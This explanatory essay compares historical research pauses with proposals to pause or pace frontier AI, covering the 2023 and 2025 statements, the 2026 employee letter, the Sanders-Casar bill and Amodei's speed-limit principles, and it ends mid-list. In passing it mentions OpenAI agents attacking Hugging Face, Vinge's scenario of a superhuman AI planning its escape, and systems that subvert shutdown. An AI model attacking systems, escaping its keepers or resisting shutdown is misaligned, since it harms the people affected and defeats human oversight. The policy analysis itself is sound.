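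The US government began the next pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox earlier that year. The White House stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing such proposals one by one.

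A funding pause does not bind anyone who has other money. Sandberg writes that after Congress banned federal funding in 1996 for research that destroys human embryos, private funders kept paying for it, some states added money to keep scientists from leaving, and the field carried on in the United States and abroad. A funding pause would restrain frontier AI much less, because private companies pay for most of it.

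President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025 went further than the 2014 pause. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and required agencies to suspend such research at home until the government had a new policy. The NIH then suspended dozens of projects, and researchers disputed whether some of them, including studies of tuberculosis, were dangerous. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write the new policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. The influenza researchers' planned 60-day pause had also overrun, lasting a year, and in both cases the work could not restart until officials finished writing rules.

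### Mirror life

The call not to build mirror life comes closest to what some campaigners want for superintelligence, because it concerns something that does not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might not recognise it either.

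In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and might be impossible to contain. Some of them had worked towards making mirror cells. The group thought building one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, some of which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

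No treaty enforces this recommendation, but few people have a reason to ignore it. Nobody sells a product that needs mirror bacteria, and researchers can pursue most of the medical benefits without them. Sandberg similarly attributes the success of bans on human reproductive cloning to very low demand.

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to a book about superintelligence, draws a comparable line for AI. It argues that a ban on research into more advanced AI could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone and make exceptions for medical AI. But the permitted and forbidden activities would be much closer together than in mirror-life research. Enlarging a mirror protein does not turn it into a mirror bacterium, whereas AI companies have repeatedly turned useful models into more powerful ones by using more computing power and better training methods.

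### Cryptography

Cryptography is harder to restrain because much of it needs only mathematics and an ordinary computer. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish encryption methods in a field that the National Security Agency (NSA) had largely had to itself. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional engineering society that speakers at a forthcoming conference might break arms export laws. The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applicants, including the computer scientist George Davida, but withdrew both orders after protests.

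The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities that would let the NSA see papers before publication. At one point he suggested that a law might require this. In 1981 a study group that included academics and an NSA representative recommended a voluntary system instead. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in their papers, and the agency seldom asked for changes. But authors could ignore its advice, and the arrangement faded as the field grew and spread to other countries.

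In the 1990s the government used export controls to try to keep strong encryption from leaving the country. Sandberg writes that these largely failed because algorithms and code were easy to copy and internet trade was growing. Secrecy orders on patents have worked better. He reports that they kept inventions out of the public domain and reduced follow-on work, even after the government lifted them. But the orders only affect inventors who apply for patents, so they don't stop a researcher from publishing a proof.

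AI can now help researchers find weaknesses in cryptography, which gives the NSA a new reason to ask for restraint. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist future quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

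The companies then made a more serious discovery. On December 2 the US government called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, and the NSA warned that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to existing systems. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted them to continue the research only through tightly defined teams that coordinated with it. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery but said there was no immediate danger.

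The two companies responded on December 5 with a joint statement that each had, while testing unreleased models, independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* quotes them as saying that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or the dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

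The statement did not announce a pause. According to the nearly complete Greek translation in To Thema Online's *Συναγερμός για την ασφάλεια του Διαδικτύου*, it argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things, and credited the point to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this to mean that the companies were continuing their tests. The companies accepted secrecy about their results, as Fermi had in 1940, but did not publicly accept any limit on the research itself. They may have agreed to smaller teams without saying so.

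Their argument is stronger for cryptography than it would be for AI research in general. A weakness in a cipher exists whether or not anyone looks for it, so finding it early gives defenders time to replace the cipher, whereas a dangerous AI model does not exist until somebody trains it. The worry about adversaries still applies to both, and it ended Szilard's first attempt at secrecy, when one group in Paris declined to take part.

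### How AI compares

The table sets out the main restraints in order. It leaves out the Baruch Plan, which never took effect.

| Restraint | Who imposed it | What it covered | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fission secrecy, 1939 | Szilard and a few colleagues | Papers on neutrons from uranium | Weeks | Joliot's group refused to join |
| Second fission secrecy, 1940 | Physicists and journal editors | Papers on uranium | Until the end of the war | Governments took over control of the secrets |
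| Nuclear inspection, since 1957 | Governments, through the IAEA and later the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons | Still in force | – |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Berg and ten colleagues | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months | Agreement at Asilomar on safety measures |
| NSA review of papers, 1981 | Researchers, at the NSA's request | Cryptography papers sent in voluntarily | Some years | Gradual disuse |
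| H5N1 pause, 2012 | 39 influenza researchers | Experiments making the virus more transmissible | One year | New safety rules in several countries |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | The White House | Federal funding for work on three kinds of virus | Just over three years | A new review process |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Building mirror bacteria | No fixed end | Only compelling evidence of safety would end it |
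| Gain-of-function order, 2025 | President Trump | Federally funded research judged dangerous | Until a new policy | The policy missed its deadline of September 2025 |
| NSA request, 2026 | The NSA, without a known legal order | Cryptography research at two AI companies | Unknown | The companies have not announced a pause |

After comparing a long list of bans, Sandberg concludes that they can work when the necessary equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, and when many parties are involved. None of the bans was completely effective. He also finds that bans affect research more than they affect finished technologies, because researchers usually work in the open and want to obey the law.

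Frontier AI has some of the features that make control easier. Few companies make the chips that training requires, and the buildings that house them are large and use a great deal of electricity. The chips resemble uranium in this respect, but there was little lawful trade in uranium in 1946, so an unauthorised mine would have been suspicious in itself. Companies buy AI chips for many ordinary purposes, and the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. An inspector would therefore have to judge what the owner was doing with them, which was the task that Lilienthal's consultants wanted to avoid. Control over chips also weakens as algorithms improve, and once a model is finished, a thief can copy its weights as easily as people copied encryption software in the 1990s.

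AI lacks two conditions that made restraint easier elsewhere. The first is agreement about the hazard. By 1946 it was clear what an atomic bomb could do to a city, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the risk of accidents from AI is subtler and depends more on theory. Since they wrote that in 2021, the Hugging Face incident has provided a real accident to discuss, but experts disagree about what it implies. The second is a small financial stake. Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of experiments, and no company had to explain the delay to its shareholders, whereas AI companies already earn money from each new generation of models. Governments also want the models for military reasons, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capability would stop being useful. Nuclear weapons have such a point, since a country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from having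 more of them.

*Can a technology really be stopped?* is more hopeful. It lists many activities that American governments already restrict, from new drugs and nuclear power to hairdressing, and argues that people would restrict AI too if they understood that superintelligence could kill them. The list does show that governments can hold back profitable industries, sometimes for decades. But most of its examples are domestic rules, which a country can adopt whatever its rivals do. The Baruch Plan needed the consent of a rival that was determined to catch up, and it failed even though both governments understood what the weapon could do.

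## How did the idea come to be applied to AI?

Early writers on superhuman AI disagreed about whether anyone could hold it back. In March 1993 the mathematician Vernor Vinge, whose novel *The Peace War* had imagined an authority that fails, told a NASA symposium that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge took the central argument of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) from the statistician I. J. Good. Good had written in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

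Vinge asked whether governments could prevent superhuman AI and, alluding to *Dune*, recalled fictional laws against building a machine like a human mind. He thought such laws would fail even if every government were terrified, because advances in automation bring economic and military advantages, and forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have a year to plan its escape for every half-minute of their time.

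Vinge had described a prisoner's dilemma. His argument explains why one country's ban would fail, but it is a weaker objection to an enforced agreement among all the countries able to build superhuman AI. In 1993 nobody knew which countries those would be. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might also emerge from computer networks or from improvements to the human brain, and no inspector could have watched all of these. Frontier training runs now need thousands of specialised chips, which an authority could control.

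### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had similar fears but wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies. "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000) discussed robotics together with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves and spread after a single accident. Joy judged defensive shields to be at least as dangerous as the threats, so the option left was what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up these technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

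Joy saw that relinquishment would need verification, which gets harder as forbidden work comes to resemble legitimate work. Inspectors could detect a nuclear test by its radioactivity, but companies would develop the new technologies for ordinary customers. He therefore expected inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online and in buildings, and strong resistance from people protecting their privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so caused them serious personal harm. Trade secrets were still an obstacle in 2026, when AI companies withheld some of the access they had promised outside evaluators.

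Joy's main precedent for relinquishment was weaker than he suggested. The United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and a treaty banned them in 1972. But that treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme after signing it. Joy's critics raised other objections. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply published online in May 2000, called relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already thought deeply about the subject.

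### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge known for applying economics to law, discussed AI in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) alongside asteroids, pandemics and particle accelerators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, notes in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* that he seemed not to know of Joy's essay or most other writing on the subject. Posner wrote that where technology itself creates the danger, "slowing down technology may therefore be the right response".

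One of Posner's tools for weighing such risks, inverse cost-benefit analysis, divides what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. Spending $10 million a year to prevent a loss of $100 trillion makes sense only if the yearly chance of disaster is around one in ten million. If experts think the chance is much higher, the government is spending too little. The method can expose neglect, but it relies on an estimate of the probability, and nobody knows how to measure the probability of an AI catastrophe.

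Posner also proposed a specialised science court, a centre for assessing catastrophic risks, and a compulsory review of risky projects before they begin, according to St. Cyr's (2006) review of *Catastrophe*. *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours*, a hostile review from the Mises Institute, describes a federal agency that would conduct the project reviews by comparing each project's costs and benefits. Such a review resembles licensing more than a general halt. According to Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, Posner meant his proposals as hypotheticals for discussion, not for immediate action.

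Posner also explained why governments neglect these dangers. Politicians gain little from preventing an event that probably will not happen anyway, and innovators hesitate to mention remote risks because doing so could hold back their field and careers.

### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in 2012 that a machine should do the restraining. His paper "Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?" describes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to surveillance systems all over the world and in control of a large number of robots. Its built-in goals would include these:

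- It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission.
- It would not change its own goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence.
- It would help to end disease and scarcity.
- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance.
- It would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The AI Nanny answers Vinge, since no country could gain by defying an enforcer that sees everything. But its builders would first have to make a superhuman machine that reliably kept to its goals, and people want to delay superintelligence largely because they don't know how to do that. The surveillance is a separate problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later examined. Goertzel presented the idea as worth considering but was not sure anyone should carry it out.

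Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy collected the ideas of this period in "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", a survey that first appeared in 2013. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people.) They divided the proposals into three groups: measures society could take, such as regulating research or giving it up; outside constraints on an AI; and designs that would make an AI safe from within. They did not consider giving up the research viable, because they found no case in which people had permanently given up a technology with so many uses. The restraints on nuclear and biological research support them, since most covered a narrow activity and many were temporary. But their objection does not apply to a delay of a few years, which could still be useful.

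### The case for slowing down

In December 2022 Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, published the essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". Many of her colleagues believed that AI might kill everyone, yet they concentrated on making it safe and rarely discussed building it more slowly. Grace thought they had dismissed the idea too quickly. She listed technologies that people had slowed or avoided despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and some medical research.

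She also questioned whether AI developers were in an arms race at all. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off with the weapon than without it. But a developer who believes that an advanced AI is likely to kill its makers too has no reason to build it first, even if somebody else might. Whether developers are in a race therefore depends partly on what they believe about the danger, so persuading them could change their behaviour without a treaty. Her essay made slowing down a subject that AI safety researchers could discuss as one practical option among others, though it did not set out a design for an authority.

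### The 2023 letter

The discussion became public three months later, in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". This was two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 and almost exactly thirty years after Vinge's talk. The signatories called on all laboratories to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. OpenAI had said that it might be important at some point to limit the growth of compute, and the signatories argued that this point had come.

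The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that the letter eventually received more than 30,000 signatures. But no leading laboratory paused in response. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that research continued and that current models are much more powerful than the original GPT-4. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, and the company had not changed its plans because of it. In July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

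The letter's signatories had no power over the laboratories, and nobody had built a way to verify a pause. The threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was also hard to apply, because developers learn what a model can do only after training it. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers known for their work on the harms of language models objected to the reasons for the pause. They argued that the letter drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from what companies were already doing to workers and the public. Other critics thought the call for a pause came too early.

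Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME that week, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his plan, governments would shut down the largest clusters of chips, track every such chip sold, and set a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. He also wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an air strike, even at some risk of war. He thus addressed two problems that the letter left open: how to keep a limit effective as training becomes more efficient, and what to do about a country that refuses. His answer to the second resembles the threats of preventive war that some people favoured when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

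In May 2023 the heads of three leading laboratories, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, joined hundreds of researchers in signing a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", but they did not agree on a remedy. Eight days earlier, Altman and two colleagues had written on OpenAI's website that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. It would oversee efforts above some level of capability or compute by inspecting systems, requiring audits and restricting how companies deployed them. They also suggested that governments or companies might agree to limit how much capability could grow each year, an early version of pacing.

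As proposed, this agency would have had more power than the IAEA, which only inspects and reports. But Altman and his colleagues did not propose stopping development. They argued that preventing superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Their proposal left the authority for the future and did not limit OpenAI's work at the time.

### The 2025 superintelligence statement

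In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do it safely and keep control of the result, and until the public strongly supported it. Unlike a fixed-length pause, which would end whether or not anyone had solved the problem, this prohibition could last indefinitely.

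The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800 signatories to the statement on the day of its release, and the Center for AI Safety later put the total at over 50,000. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. A poll released with the statement found that about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable. This suggests that many people would support a ban in principle, but it does not show what they would give up for one.

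The statement did not say how anyone would measure either condition or who would enforce the ban. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) misread it as a call to suspend work on artificial general intelligence, a lower level of capability than the statement covered, which would make the ban much wider. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objected that the statement lacked detail and that a moratorium would be difficult to put into practice. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that people have to agree on a goal before anyone will work out the details.

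The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that the two conditions reappeared in March 2026 in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which also called for an off-switch and a ban on self-replicating systems. According to Dawn, the declaration's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

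### Pacing the Frontier

Four months later, on July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The employees warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that AI capabilities could then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools, both technical and institutional, that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

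The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi considers this the main reason so many people could sign. They had to believe only that a slowdown might become necessary and that nobody could arrange one at short notice. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

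A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names on the first day, of which 267 were anonymous. By August 4 there were more than 1,300, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). A count that thezvi reproduces from the launch day shows how unevenly the support was spread:

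| Company | Signatories | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind's staff | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough because they rely on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Support was much stronger among senior people. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. thezvi found xAI conspicuously absent.

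The signatories agreed more on the request than on what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted their differences, which are plain in their published comments. One OpenAI employee promised to fight any permanent pause, while his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also signed. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. This was consistent with his criticism of the 2025 statement, because the signatories were now requesting the mechanism he had found missing.

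The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported three objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. This is a serious objection to a slowdown but a weaker one to the insiders' letter, which asked for international tools partly so that no country would have to slow down alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". Competition explains why they might not, but it does not excuse executives from taking smaller steps alone. Other critics suspected established companies of seeking rules that would keep out newcomers, a motive that is hard to prove or rule out. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attacked rival laboratories for their talk of doom on the same day that Meta's chief scientist signed the letter.

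Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter much too mild. It opens by saying that AI could create a better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers promising better commutes from a bridge that many experts expected to collapse. He also doubted that better security or oversight would contain a self-improving machine. thezvi agreed that the wording was softer than the danger warranted, but defended it as necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

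### The call for a global moratorium

On September 29, 2026, the day President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord, civil society groups issued a far more drastic demand. The signatories wanted governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI at once and start negotiating a binding treaty. They told companies to stop building new frontier models and deploying existing ones, and investors to stop funding them. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records the call, and *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), by Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group that signed it, includes the text.

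The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

1. Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, including the means of containing them and shutting them down.
2. Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
3. The law makes companies prevent human rights and environmental harms, and holds them and their executives liable.
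4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including runaway recursive self-improvement.
5. Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Legislators could meet most of these conditions by passing and enforcing laws, but they cannot create the scientific consensus that the 2025 statement requires. In other ways the moratorium goes further. It could take existing products off the market, whereas the 2023 letter would have left GPT-4 on sale. It defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm, without a compute threshold, so governments would have to decide which models it covers. The signatories also gave broader reasons, putting more weight on fraud, surveillance, weapons, lost entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth than on the threat to humanity's existence.

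### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2023 the heads of the leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement about extinction but not a request to pause. By September 2025, senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had joined a call for international "red lines" on AI, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported. In June 2026 Anthropic asked the major laboratories to consider a coordinated pause, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and the employees' letter followed a month later. This sequence suggests that the Hugging Face attack sped up a change already under way. The other main cause was the automation of AI research, which the letter's signatories said might be close.

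Concern about present harms, once mainly an argument against a pause, also became an argument for one. Gebru and Bender had criticised the 2023 letter for neglecting such harms, while the groups behind the 2026 moratorium gave them as reasons for stopping. These were mostly different people, so the shift does not show that the earlier critics changed their minds. Someone can now support a halt because of present harms, without believing that superintelligence is near.

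Governments joined in more cautiously. On September 21, 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that they did not ask for a slowdown.

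The demands moved away from a fixed period. Campaigners asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and a ban with conditions in 2025. In 2026 the employees, who were best placed to slow down, asked for the least. They wanted a way to slow down but did not say when to use it. The civil society groups asked for an immediate halt that year but did not explain how to verify one. Amodei went further than the employees in September and proposed limits on the rate of progress, but he did not want training to stop.

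In October, around 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, addressed a narrower problem by calling for an international body to set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, which would call for better engineering rather than a halt.

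## What could the authority look like, and what could it order?

By the end of 2026, legislators, company heads and researchers had outlined five main kinds of authority: a national agency, a legal speed limit, a treaty that halts progress, a single international laboratory, and a body that sets common standards. Some of these could forbid a training run, while others could only delay it or attach conditions.

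To compare the proposals, suppose an American company plans to start training a model in March 2027 with 10²⁷ FLOP of compute. A critic of Anthropic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) says today's frontier runs are about that size. Training will take four months. The company wants its researchers to use the model from July to help design a successor, and it hopes to start selling the model in the autumn. It expects the model to outperform most professionals at programming and mathematics. The model's safeguards meet the company's own standards, but its monitoring software cannot follow all of the model's reasoning.

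### A national agency

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming" and included a summary instead of the full text. Common Dreams later reported, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, that the two had introduced it that month. The summary describes the main powers but does not define important terms, including the "advanced AI development" that companies would have to pause.

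Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition would be illegal:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

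The first definition covers any system that matches people across a "broad range" of tasks, so it is much wider than the usual one, which requires AI to outperform people at nearly everything. A lawyer could argue that some models already on sale qualify, in which case the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. The press release uses narrower wording, banning systems that "surpass" human intelligence. It also bans systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, whereas the summary would let a company repair them by removing those abilities under the agency's supervision.

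The agency would have cabinet rank, so its policy could change with each president. A board of AI experts would advise it but could not overrule it. The agency would monitor frontier models, including research models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, at every stage of their life cycle. The pause on advanced development would last until the agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

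A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means a court dissolves the company. The threat of prison can deter executives even when an authority catches too few offenders for fines to work.

The company in the example could not start its run in March if the agency was still writing its rules. Once the rules were ready, the agency would review the plan. Depending on how it read "broad range", the agency might decide that a model that outperforms most professionals at programming and mathematics already counts as superintelligence, in which case the pause would become a permanent ban.

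### A speed limit in law

Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The essay he published on November 30 instead outlines five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air describe them in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before they release it. They disclose serious incidents to the public.
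2. Government agencies, or private organisations that the government licenses, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, even if the company only wants to train it or use it internally.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who may come from the government or from licensed organisations.
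4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and the agency could extend it.
5. An agency sets levels of capability and the safety and security requirements for each. It can block the training or use of any model that reaches a level without meeting the requirements.

An official would need evidence that a model was dangerous to block it for unacceptable risk. Capability levels shift the burden to the company, because a model without the required safeguards would stay blocked even if nobody had found an imminent danger. Amodei prefers capability levels to a cap on compute, and suggests giving the job to the AI safety body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and thezvi quotes Amodei as writing that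 compliance should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly caused.

The waiting period is the most original of the five. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing it to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away. If AI could build its own successor in two weeks, a company without a waiting period could go through 26 generations in a year. When each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait would limit the company to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four, even if building each model took no time.

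At today's pace the effect would be smaller. If each generation takes six months to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most half, and the company could keep working with its older models in the meantime. It might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significant" on its own. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that the proposal would let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Companies now do frontier training runs once or twice a year, so a limit of four to six generations a year would indeed leave plenty of room to speed up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found Anthropic's models already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether the agency would use its power to extend the wait.

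Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raise the more basic objection that judging models one at a time cannot work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model could become. Companies might then carry on as before with official approval. The same objection applies to the reviews that would follow the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. Advocates of capability levels can partly answer this objection, since an agency could require strong safeguards for every model above a certain level without predicting what each one would do, although someone would still have to decide which safeguards are strong enough.

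thezvi doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company determined to get round them. He notes that Anthropic already keeps two documents, one that it wrote to comply with California's law and a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

In the autumn, Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft bill that was weaker than its chief executive's proposal, and the draft then leaked. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino added that the ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the draft restricted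 the government's power to block models except when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. He praised the November essay but wanted to see whether Anthropic would lobby for it.

People also disagree about which companies such a law should cover. In June 2026 Anthropic published a regulatory framework for developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The critic in Hot Air complains that 10²⁵ FLOP is only 1% of the compute in a current frontier run, and that California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. The framework's revenue and spending tests would still exempt most small developers, but they would also exempt a small laboratory that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

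Under Amodei's five principles, the company in the example would file its risk assessment before March. The agency could refuse permission if it decided that a model this capable needed more complete monitoring. Otherwise training would go ahead and finish at the end of June. The company could probably use the model for safety research immediately, but could not use it to improve a successor until the end of August or September. If the model passed its tests, the company could still sell it in the autumn as planned.

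### OpenAI's limits on intelligence

OpenAI has suggested that companies agree on limits to capability itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed basing these limits partly on perplexity, the measure of text prediction that the company has begun to publish. Developers calculate it as follows:

1. They give the model a text that it did not see in training. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.
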